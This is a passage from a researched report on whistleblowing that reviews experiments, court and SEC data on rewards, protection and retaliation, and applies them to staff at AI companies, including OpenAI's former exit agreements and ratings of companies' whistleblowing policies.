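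Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and did nothing for the victims. In half the conditions, the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and whether they knew that the crime had cost them money. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

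| Condition | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four rows and had no effect in the other. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, also found that rewards increased reporting in the laboratory, as did fines for staying silent and a simple command to report. The effect of the command suggests that some people only need to hear that reporting is expected of them. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, compared rewards, protection, duties and liabilities in experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees. Working adults are a better guide to workplaces than students are, but these participants were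 responding to scenarios, where reporting takes less courage than it does at work.

The usual objection to rewards is that payment may displace the wish to do right, an effect psychologists call motivational crowding. If a whistleblower takes no money, she and everyone else can be confident that she acted on principle. A reward makes greed a possible explanation, and if that troubles her more than the money pleases her, she becomes less likely to report.

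Butler and colleagues set out a model that makes the condition exact. In slightly simplified notation, an employee reports if

x + 2M(2g − 1) + 2A(2h − 1) > 0

where

- x is the money she gains or loses by reporting;
- M is how much she cares about doing the right thing, in dollars;
- g is the probability, in her view, that reporting is the right thing;
- A is how much she cares about public approval, in dollars;
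- h is the probability, in her view, that the public will approve.

A reward that changes only x can only encourage her to report. It can crowd out reporting only if it also lowers g or h. Suppose approval is her only motive besides money, with A at $10, and she thinks approval is 60% likely. Without a reward, her monetary payoff from reporting is −$2.50 and the approval term is $4, so the total is $1.50 and she reports. The reward raises the monetary payoff to $2.50, but if it also makes her think approval is only 40% likely, the approval term falls to −$4. The total is then −$1.50, and she stays silent.

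The students showed no sign of this kind of crowding out. When the public knew about its loss, the prospect of faces raised reporting by 36 points if there was a reward and slightly lowered it if there wasn't. If payment had made approval matter less, the faces would have raised reporting less with a reward than without one.

The third row is the exception. The reward had no effect when the public knew about the harm but couldn't respond. Butler and colleagues offer two guesses. Visible harm may strengthen the moral motive, which payment then displaces, or turning down the money may let employees prove to themselves that they are loyal. The first guess doesn't fit well with the unpaid figures, since visible harm barely raised reporting when there was no reward (23% against 19%). Each percentage also comes from only about 26 people, so I would not draw strong conclusions from that row.

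*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* gives more support to the worry about displacement. In its experiment, whose participants included auditors and accountants, financial incentives could discourage reporting in certain contexts. The experiment focused on programmes that pay only when a case exceeds a minimum value. Someone whose case is too small may come to see reporting as something people do for money, then find that they won't be paid. The students in Santa Barbara never faced this, because everyone who reported a crime qualified. An AI employee worried about a lawful danger would be in the same position as someone whose case is too small, since reward programmes pay for reports of violations.

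Companies complain that rewards from regulators will tempt staff to bypass internal channels. Iwasaki, in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, considers this fear unjustified. In his survey, which used hypothetical cases, external rewards discouraged internal reporting less among people who cared more about others.

### Approval and disapproval

The faces were free to send and carried no money. Averaged over the reward conditions, the prospect of receiving them still lowered reporting by about 16 points when the public was unaware of its loss, and raised it by about 16 points when the public was aware. Butler and colleagues think employees expected people who knew they had been harmed to see whistleblowers as heroes, and people who didn't know to see them as snitches. However, the increase came entirely from employees who were also offered a reward.

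Fear of disapproval kept some employees quiet, but they were mostly wrong to expect it. Members of the public sent smiling faces 63% of the time and frowning faces 4% of the time. People who didn't know about their loss were more likely to smile than people who did, perhaps because those who knew were annoyed at the whole firm. An AI employee who assumes that the public will see a leak as treachery could be making the same mistake.

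This experiment left out colleagues' opinions, which probably matter more than strangers'. In a review of earlier research, Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) write that people who took part in questionable behaviour often denigrate those who speak against it. Loyalty to colleagues may also have affected the Santa Barbara results. Employees whose firm had done well relative to their own performance in the opening tasks, and who therefore owed more to their teammates, were less willing to report the manager.

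### Protection and the quality of reports

Protection makes honest reports less risky, but it also gives employees who expect to lose their jobs a reason to make dishonest ones, because filing a complaint can make them harder to dismiss. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested this with 600 participants, nearly all of them students, at the University of Hamburg. In each round, an employer chose whether to break a rule for profit at a third party's expense. An employee then decided whether to report, a prosecutor decided whether to pay for an investigation, and the employer decided whether to dismiss the employee. Half the employees were less productive than their potential replacements, so employers had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they reported.

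One version of the experiment offered employees no protection. A second protected any employee who made a report, as a simplified model of laws that require only a reasonable belief that wrongdoing occurred. A third protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the wrongdoing.

| Outcome | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive staff who report real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% | 92% |
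| More productive staff who report real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive staff who report when nothing is wrong | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive staff who report when nothing is wrong | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that lead to an investigation | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Protection for any report greatly increased true reports, and increased false ones even more. Bayes' rule shows what this did to the value of a report. Let w be the share of employers who break the rule, t the share of employees who report when they do, and f the share who report when they don't. The probability that a report is true is then

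wt / (wt + (1 − w)f)

Without protection, wrongdoing occurred in about 40% of cases. Averaged across the two kinds of employee, about 70% reported it when it occurred, and 19% made a report when it hadn't. At those rates, 71% of reports would be true. With protection for any report, the three rates were about 48%, 93% and 60%, so 59% of reports would be true. Mechtenberg and colleagues measured nearly the same shares directly (71% and 58%). Prosecutors apparently noticed that reports had become less reliable, because they investigated a smaller share of those they received.

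As a result, protection did little to expose wrongdoing. The chance that an offence was both reported and investigated (t multiplied by the share of reports that prosecutors investigated) was about 65% without protection and 60% when any report protected the employee. Employers behaved no better with this protection. A smaller share of reports would be true where wrongdoing is rarer. If only 10% of employers committed an offence and employees behaved as before, the probability that a report was true would be 29% without protection and 15% with it.

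Requiring confirmation removed most false reports and kept most true ones, but investigations in that version were instant and always correct. When the researchers made investigations miss 30% of offences, employers committed offences more often. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the confirmation requirement as policy, because real whistleblowers can wait years for a court to confirm their reports.

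The design also encouraged false reports more than most workplaces would. Employers dismissed nearly all the less productive staff they could, any report fully protected the employee from dismissal, and false reports went unpunished. The prosecutor learned only that a report existed, whereas a real investigator can read reports, ask questions and discard the weak ones.

### From students to AI researchers

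In the Hamburg experiment, a dismissed employee lost less than €3. No one knows how a $5 reward or a smiling face would affect someone with millions of dollars in shares. A reward large enough to matter to that person might also arouse much more suspicion about their motives, which experiments with small payments can't test. These experiments are therefore a more reliable guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

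Colleagues at an AI company also know one another, sometimes for years and across several employers. Waytz and colleagues found the largest effects of loyalty among friends and relatives, so experiments with strangers may understate its effect in a small research community. Rewards may also be less effective there. Butler and colleagues cite a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu in which rewards strongly deterred corruption in one-off dealings but had a limited effect when the same people interacted repeatedly.

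A company that sets up a reporting channel but does little with the reports could make matters worse. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which, when punishment for misconduct was mild, almost nobody used the internal system and misconduct was more common than with no system. The channel seemed to free people from feeling that they had to behave well themselves. An AI company's hotline could have a similar effect if engineers come to treat safety as the hotline's responsibility, though the experiment did not involve safety engineers.

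The experimental results are hardest to apply to AI when the risk is uncertain. The employees in the Hamburg and Santa Barbara experiments knew what counted as an offence. An AI researcher may believe there is a 10% chance that a planned model will cause a disaster, while her manager puts it at 1%, and no investigation can establish who is right before the model is released. Her report can't be classed as true or false, as reports in Hamburg could, so a rule that protects only confirmed reports would not protect her. A rule that protects any sincere warning would, but it would also cover a colleague who claimed to be worried because he expected a bad performance review. The regulator could tell the two apart only by examining their reasoning, which requires technical staff.

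## What records and surveys from other industries show

In real workplaces, employees who report wrongdoing risk their jobs. Court files, enforcement statistics and surveys give some idea of how often employees report wrongdoing and what they lose by doing so.

### Who brings fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, and had 216 cases left after further checks. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the problem to light. This wasn't always the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, the press gave that name to an employee, Sherron Watkins, but Dyck and colleagues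 credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal.

In a set of 216 corporate frauds, the company's own management or board revealed 64. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed only 10.5% and the SEC 7%, although investors rely on both to catch false accounts.

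Employees do well in this comparison because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, while a short seller has to search financial reports for it. The true figure may be higher than 17%, since a journalist who seemed to find a fraud alone may have had a secret tip from an employee. But the sample contains only exposed frauds, so it can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and said nothing, or how many frauds ended early because an employee complained to the right manager.

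### Whether rewards bring out more cases

Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who knows of a fraud on the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These lawsuits, called qui tam suits, are available more often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, than in most other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample and 14% of the others.

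Dyck and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the difference between health care and other industries. Staff in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, and companies with fewer layers of management might give more employees a view of what executives do. Neither explained the gap. Weak lawsuits were also less common in health care than elsewhere, which counts against the idea that rewards mainly attract false claims. However, judging by the percentages, the sample had fewer than 30 health-care cases, so a few different outcomes would have changed the result noticeably.

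Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample, 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits filed by whistleblowers between 1994 and 2012. They also had a better comparison. Federal appeals courts each cover one part of the United States, and three of them made rulings in 1994, 2002 and 2007 that raised what whistleblowers in their areas could expect to receive. Dey and colleagues compared the change in those areas with the change elsewhere over the same years.

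Higher rewards led to 6.9% more lawsuits. The average court district received about three a year, so this is roughly one extra lawsuit per district every five years. The new cases don't seem to have been worse than the old ones. Government investigations, which tend to last longer when a case is promising, became 36.5% longer. The share of cases that the government joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. These rulings increased existing rewards, and introducing a reward where there was none could have a larger effect.

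Whistleblowers in those areas were no less likely to have told their employer first. This supports Iwasaki's view, based on hypothetical cases, that companies worry too much about rewards drawing staff away from internal channels. The evidence is incomplete, though, because Dey and colleagues saw only complaints that reached a court. If higher rewards led some employees to sue over problems their managers would otherwise have solved, the data would not include the earlier complaints that managers did solve, which are needed for comparison.

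Rewards may also prevent wrongdoing, which counts of lawsuits don't measure. Heemin Lee found that companies exposed to state reward laws became 7% less likely to commit accounting fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the evidence on reward programmes "rather encouraging" in their literature survey, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*.

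The evidence for legal protection is weaker. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees who report fraud at listed US companies more protection against dismissal. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 18% of the frauds before the law and 13% after it. Over the same period the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which left a smaller share for everyone else. If cases exposed by auditors are excluded, employees exposed 19% of the frauds before the law and 17% after it. The law may have made little difference, though there were only about two years of data in which to detect an effect.

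### What the SEC pays

The SEC runs a separate reward programme for tips about securities violations. A tip can earn money only if it leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, although two people sent about 12,000 of them. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down claims from 275.

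The SEC does not publish the share of tips that lead to payment. Dividing the 48 recipients by the 15,000 tips from everyone except the two prolific senders gives about 0.3%, or one recipient for every 300 tips. This is a rough guide, because most awards are for tips from earlier years and several people can share an award. People who claim an award do better, and about 15% of those whose claims the SEC decided that year succeeded. Winning an award doesn't guarantee money. One whistleblower who had saved the SEC's staff a great deal of time won an award but had received nothing when the order was issued, because the SEC had collected nothing from the offender.

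The $60 million averages $4,000 for each of those 15,000 tips. An insider with documents is presumably much more likely than the average sender to receive an award, but can't count on one, because it depends on whether the agency investigates, how large the penalty is and whether the offender pays.

The amounts also vary widely from year to year. The agency had paid over $255 million to 47 people the year before, so the average award fell from about $5.4 million to about $1.3 million while the number of recipients hardly changed. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, links the lower total to a 17% cut in the agency's staff and to new enforcement priorities. A few very large cases can also inflate one year's total. The agency then denied all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in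 First Quarter of 2026*). By August 2026 total payments were slightly ahead of the previous year's, but Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, reported that the average award had never been smaller.

### What happens to people who report

Employees exposed 27 of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, and in ten cases they hid their identity. In 14 of the other 17 (82%), the whistleblower said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town. A lawyer for James Bingham, who reported fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". Three employees did become rich from qui tam settlements, which paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after several years.

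This 82%, now a standard figure for the consequences of whistleblowing, describes 14 people. Dey and colleagues had accounts from 897 employees who had complained inside their companies before suing. About 80% described some form of retaliation, and 37% said the company had fired them. Harassment (16%) and threats (10%) were the next most common forms. Most said the company had ignored the complaint, and only 6% said it had opened an investigation.

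All of these figures come from people in a legal dispute with their employer, who have good reason to make its behaviour sound as bad as they honestly can. They are also the people most likely to have suffered. Suppose that 1,000 employees report problems to their managers, and that the companies punish 100 and treat the other 900 fairly. If 80 of the punished employees and 20 of the others go to court, 80% of the lawsuits will involve retaliation, although the companies retaliated against only 10% of the employees who reported problems.

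Sealed cases probably add to this bias. Courts keep False Claims Act lawsuits secret while the government investigates, and about 2,500 from the period were still secret when Dey and colleagues collected their data. Some stayed secret because the whistleblower still worked at the company and had persuaded a judge not to reveal the lawsuit, so whistleblowers who kept their jobs are more likely to be missing from the data.

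Dyck and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. If people speak only when they expect to gain more than they lose, those who would have suffered most stay silent, and the recorded losses are too small. Both arguments can be right, because lawsuits may exaggerate how often companies punish employees who report and still understate what would have happened to those who didn't dare.

Dey and colleagues looked up 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site to find out how they fared later. On average, the whistleblowers found another job after about a year.

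| Compared with the job at the accused company | Next job | Most recent job, about eight years after the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Better or equivalent | 52% | 58% |
| Worse | 10% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 21% | 16% |
| Unclear from the profile | 16% | 15% |
| In a different industry | 35% | 42% |
| In a different state | 16% | 24% |

These results are better than what Bingham's lawyer predicted for him. They may make outcomes look better than they were, because people whose careers had collapsed would have less reason to keep a profile on the site. Some of those who changed industry would have done so anyway.

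Dey and colleagues then matched 86 whistleblowers with coworkers who had held similar jobs at the same company. They had no pay data, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Compared with their coworkers, the whistleblowers ended up in neighbourhoods where incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a difference of $5,500 to $6,500 a year that persisted for a decade. They were also more likely to have unpaid debts that led to court judgments or claims on their property, mostly in the first year. The researchers found no increase in bankruptcies, divorces or trouble with the law, but public records don't cover depression or anxiety.

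Against this loss they set an expected reward of about $140,000. They calculated it from an 18.5% chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower:

0.185 × $3.8 million × 0.20 ≈ $140,000

This would cover an income loss of $6,500 a year for more than two decades, and Dey and colleagues conclude that rewards largely make up for the financial harm. Most individuals don't recover their losses this way, because by the same figures more than four in five lawsuits produce nothing. The rest produce an average of $760,000, about four years after filing. On average, whistleblowers gain more than they lose, but an employee with a mortgage and no savings may care more about the most likely result, which is several years of lower income and no award.

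People outside the company face different risks. Dyck and colleagues found that half the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client in the same year or soon after, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out another way. Exposing a fraud didn't clearly help them win new clients. Journalists who broke a fraud story did better. Of the 17 who did, 18% moved to a better job within a year and none to a worse one, compared with 10% and 12% of colleagues in similar positions. Third-party evaluators of AI models are in some ways closer to the auditors, since they need continued access to the company they might criticise, but they can't cite an auditor's legal duties if the company objects.

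Half of the financial analysts who exposed frauds were already in their profession's leading ranking, compared with about 10% of the other analysts who covered the same companies. A strong reputation may make a critic easier to believe and harder to punish, which would help explain why so many public dissenters at AI companies are prominent researchers.

### Reports inside companies

Most complaints never reach a court or a newspaper. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells these systems and so has a commercial interest in the findings. Companies that used the systems more actively faced fewer lawsuits. "Active" use meant that more employees reported, their reports had more detail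 and management followed up more, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Welch writes in Security Magazine that companies with more reports were also more profitable and paid less to settle the lawsuits they faced.

A hotline may prevent lawsuits by warning managers early. But well-run companies might receive more internal reports and face fewer lawsuits even if the hotline contributed nothing, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations. The finding does count against the common assumption that a company with many internal complaints must have many problems.

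The number of reports depends both on how much goes wrong and on how willing people are to report it. If employees see 100 problems in a year and report 20% of them, the company receives 20 reports. If better management halves the number of problems and greater trust raises the share reported to 60%, the company receives 30. An outsider who saw only the totals would conclude that things had got worse. A company could also cut its total by frightening its staff. If OpenAI published only the number of reports to its hotline, readers couldn't tell whether a low number meant few problems or frightened staff. They would learn more from the share of reports that investigators confirmed and what managers did about them, especially alongside an anonymous survey that asked staff about concerns they hadn't reported.

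Formal hotlines also play a small part in disputes that end in court. Of the whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' sample who complained internally, 38% went to their direct supervisor and 34% to top management, while only 2% to 4% used a hotline. Perhaps companies resolve most hotline complaints before they become lawsuits. Some companies may also have had no hotline, or one that didn't work. Dey and colleagues cite Soltes (2020), who tested 250 companies and found that 20% had obstacles to reporting, such as wrong telephone numbers or broken websites.

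### What employees say they would do

Surveys can reach people who stayed silent, so in principle they fill the largest gap in the records. Corporate Compliance Insights' *84% of Leaders Expect Effects From AI Regulation Over Next Year* (2026) reports the results of one run by Outten & Golden. Of more than 1,000 Americans, 22% said they had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work, and one in three said they would not report misconduct because they feared retaliation. More than 40% had never heard of government programmes that offer whistleblowers confidentiality, protection and money. Outten & Golden earns fees from whistleblowers, so it benefits from publicity about the fear of retaliation and about the programmes.

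The published results don't include how many witnesses reported what they saw, or how many suffered for reporting it. The one-in-three figure is about what people expect to do. It must include some people who had witnessed nothing, because it is larger than the share who had witnessed something. Someone who has never had to report a manager may not know how they would behave.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, and found that the factors associated with intending to report wrongdoing differ from those associated with actually reporting it. A change that makes more employees say they would speak up may therefore do little to increase the number who do. People who were closer to the wrongdoer were more likely to say they would report, whereas the participants in Waytz and colleagues' first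 study were more lenient towards relatives than strangers. Closeness at work may differ from kinship, since sitting near someone also gives a better view of what they are doing.

It is less clear how large the gap is between intending to report wrongdoing and doing so. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that researchers constantly repeated the warning that stated intentions don't predict behaviour but had hardly tested it since the 2005 analysis. The gap is hard to measure directly because researchers would have to ask people what they would do and then wait for some of them to encounter real wrongdoing.

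### From fraud to AI risk

Inside knowledge probably matters even more at AI companies than it did in these frauds, where a short seller could at least study published accounts. Some possible misconduct at AI companies, such as lying to investors or overcharging a government department, would be ordinary fraud much like the cases in these records, so the findings on rewards should apply fairly directly to their staff.

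Unlike corporate fraud, most of what worries AI safety researchers involves no unlawful act with a measurable loss. Dyck and colleagues could use a $3 million settlement to tell serious cases from weak ones, and share prices fell by an average of 20% around the day a fraud came to light. A False Claims Act lawsuit concerns money the government has lost. A skipped safety test may have caused no loss so far. A study of AI companies using Dyck and colleagues' method would leave out Kokotajlo and Saunders's complaint about the release of GPT-4 in India, unless shareholders had sued over it and received at least $3 million.

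Even if a reward programme covered such dangers, the sums in these records are small compared with what some AI employees could lose. The engineer in the earlier example had an expected gain from reporting of $200,000 and an expected cost of $600,000. Adding the average False Claims Act reward of $140,000 to her gain would still leave it $260,000 below the cost. A settlement with a very large AI company might be far above the average, but her shares in such a company might also be worth far more than average.

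The evidence on later careers is the hardest to apply to AI companies. Whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' sample lived in neighbourhoods with a median income of about $75,000, and many recovered by changing industry. An accountant or a nurse can do much the same work for thousands of employers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a researcher who can't work for any of them has to give up that kind of work, even if the next job pays well. But these companies compete fiercely for researchers, and one of them may want to hire a rival's critic.

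## Contracts, equity and company reporting policies

A researcher who finds a job at a rival can still lose her vested equity, the shares or share-like units she has already earned at her old company. OpenAI threatened departing staff with this loss until May 2024, when Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, exposed its exit agreements. The company gave leavers long, restrictive documents, and those who didn't sign promptly risked losing their equity. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which summarises Piper's reporting, describes the threat as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

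Departing employees who signed the agreement could never criticise OpenAI or acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Piper's first report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Current staff therefore had no easy way to find out what they would have to sign. Anyone who later broke these terms could lose the same equity.

### How OpenAI's exit terms worked

OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, which worked much like shares, and many employees reportedly earned more from these units than from their salaries. The paperwork they signed on joining said they would lose even their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Few people seem to have given this term much thought, because a general release normally only waives legal claims against the employer. The release OpenAI gave departing employees also banned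 them from criticizing the company.

The threat therefore applied to money people had already earned. In an ordinary severance deal, an employer might offer an extra $50,000 for silence, and a departing employee who refused would keep everything the company already owed her. An employee leaving OpenAI with $2 million in vested units risked losing all of it by refusing. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

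Refusing to sign was expensive even for someone with nothing to disclose. Suppose the departing employee with $2 million sees a one-in-five chance that she will ever want to criticise the company in public. If she expects OpenAI to carry out its threat, refusing means giving up $2 million for a freedom she will probably never use. She has 60 days to decide, and the events that would make her want to speak may be years away. Most people in her position would probably sign, though Kokotajlo refused.

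A non-disparagement agreement can prohibit speech that a non-disclosure agreement allows. An engineer bound only by a non-disclosure agreement can't reveal an unpublished test result, but she can still argue on a podcast that the company's published safety rules are too weak. A non-disparagement agreement would prohibit that criticism too. OpenAI's agreement would have covered criticism based entirely on publicly known facts, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*.

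Such a ban also distorts what the public hears, because former employees remain free to praise the company. Suppose 100 people leave, of whom 30 think its safety work is poor and 20 think it is excellent, and one in ten of each group would speak publicly. The public would hear from three critics and two supporters without the ban, but only from the two supporters with it. If the agreement is also secret, outsiders can't tell why no critics have spoken.

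OpenAI also controlled whether leavers could sell what they owned. Staff could turn their units into cash only at tender offers, which the company organised from time to time. According to accounts published in 2024, leavers who refused to sign would be excluded from future tender offers. Suppose a leaver could sell $2 million of units at the next one. If the company excludes her, she must wait for a stock market listing, and she thinks the units are equally likely to be worth $2 million or nothing by then. Exclusion costs her $1 million in expected value, even though the company has cancelled nothing. A promise never to cancel vested units is therefore worth much less without an equal right to sell them.

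### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI gave up most of these terms within days of Piper's first report. It promised never to cancel vested units, including those of people who had refused to sign. It also told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and promised to remove them from its standard exit documents.

Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Leaked documents then cast doubt on his claim, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. In April 2023 he had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled staff equity, and Piper said those documents contained some of the sweeping terms. He had the chance to read the terms but may not have done so.

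Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But the blogger Hasnain, quoting Vox, points out that Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees with vested units that they had to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". The letter stated the condition plainly, which is hard to reconcile with Kwon's account of when his team noticed it.

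In July 2024 the dispute over what former OpenAI employees could say in public widened to include what staff could tell the government. Insiders complained to the SEC that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, Transformer reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Even if OpenAI didn't intend to prevent them, an employee who can't afford to lose a lawsuit may treat an ambiguous clause as a ban.

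Promises not to enforce a clause have the same weakness. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise left it and its competitors free to propose similar contracts in future. They also note that the threat of a lawsuit can deter someone even if the employer would probably lose. If a former employee thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would make her pay $1 million, her expected loss is $100,000, and she would have to pay a lawyer even if she won.

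### Gag clauses at other companies

Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. In late 2025 the institute asked companies whether any of their agreements could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. Anthropic said it had no such restrictions. OpenAI and Google said their clauses could limit public disclosure but left staff free to report concerns internally or to regulators.

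OpenAI added that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only where the company and the employee have each agreed not to criticise the other. This protects the employee from attacks on her reputation by the company, but it still keeps her criticism from the public. These answers are the companies' own descriptions of contracts that outsiders mostly can't read.

Meta went further than OpenAI and enforced such a clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta said this broke a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving, and took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court. An emergency ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Her lawyer says he can't promote the book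 either. At a public event in London in late 2025, she mimed sealed lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook, Transformer reports.

The book remained on sale, and the dispute may well have brought it readers. But Wynn-Williams can't answer questions about it or respond when Meta disputes what she wrote. Current employees can see from her case that the company will enforce non-disparagement agreements. US labour officials have ruled some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses unlawful.

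### How shares can silence people without a gag clause

Even if an employer removes every ban on criticism, the way it pays people can still make criticism expensive. AI companies usually release shares to employees gradually, a process called vesting, and employees who leave or lose their jobs forfeit their unvested shares. Suppose a researcher is granted $4 million in shares, a quarter of which vest each year. After one year she owns $1 million and would lose the other $3 million if dismissed. If signing an open letter raises her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, signing costs her $300,000 on average.

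The company can dismiss her without mentioning the letter. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff are employed at will, which in the United States means the employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Retaliation is still illegal in some circumstances, but she would have to prove that the company had retaliated.

This cost changes over time. After three years only $1 million of her shares remain unvested, and the same ten-point risk costs her $100,000. But if the share price triples in her first year, her unvested shares become worth $9 million, and signing costs her $900,000. A company's success can therefore make its employees less willing to criticise it, even if their opinions and contracts haven't changed.

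Nobody can take away an employee's vested shares because she criticized the company, unless a contract allows it. But if she can't sell them, her wealth still rises and falls with the company's value. If her criticism lowers that value by 1%, she loses $10,000 for every $1 million she holds. If 1,000 colleagues hold an average of $1 million each, they lose $10 million between them, and some may blame her. This pressure comes from friends and teammates, even if managers do nothing.

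Owning shares also gives former employees a reason to be careful about criticizing the company. Someone who left two years ago can no longer be fired, but she may own several million dollars of the company's stock and hope to sell it at a good price in the next tender offer. A critic with friends inside the company may expect to be included in later sales, or worry about being excluded.

Equity can also make dissent easier. An employee who has sold $5 million of shares can afford a lawyer and several years without a salary, which a junior accountant who discovers a fraud usually can't. A large shareholder may also want the company to avoid a scandal that would destroy its value. It is very hard to measure how often shares keep people quiet, since someone who stays silent for money has little reason to admit it.

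### What the written policies promise

Employees can avoid the risks of public criticism by using an internal reporting channel, if the rules protect them. The Future of Life Institute scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies in November 2025, and its July 2026 edition added the French company Mistral.

| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
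| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 |

The institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It took most of them from international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. It groups the criteria into five areas, shown here with the 2026 scores of the five highest-scoring companies.

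| Area | What the criteria cover | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Who can report, what they can report and to whom | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection | Confidentiality, bans on retaliation, exceptions to gag clauses | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | Independence, deadlines, expertise, appeals | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Quality control | Training, records, statistics, outside audits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
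| AI safety | Reports of broken safety commitments or misleading test results | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The overall score is the average of the five areas. Before rounding, Anthropic's is

(8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10) / 5 = 5.65

The areas count equally but contain different numbers of criteria. The channels area has eight and the AI safety area has four, so each AI safety criterion affects the total twice as much as each channels criterion.

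Small differences between the leading companies' scores mean little. In the July edition, the Future of Life Institute lists Google's AI safety score as 9, although it gives Google 10 on all four criteria in that area. A 10 would raise Google's overall score to about 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's.

In November 2025 every company scored zero on eight criteria:

- checking for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation ends;
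- protecting the staff who receive and investigate reports;
- confirming receipt of a report within seven days;
- letting the person who reported appeal against the outcome;
- measuring how well the system works;
- setting rules for how long to keep reports;
- training employees, managers and investigators;
- getting an outside body to audit and certify the system.

An appeal matters most when the first investigator misunderstands a technical problem or answers to the manager responsible for it. Later checks for retaliation matter because it can be slow. A manager who resents a report made in March may wait until the annual review in December to give the employee who made it a poor rating. An investigator who closed the case in April would miss this.

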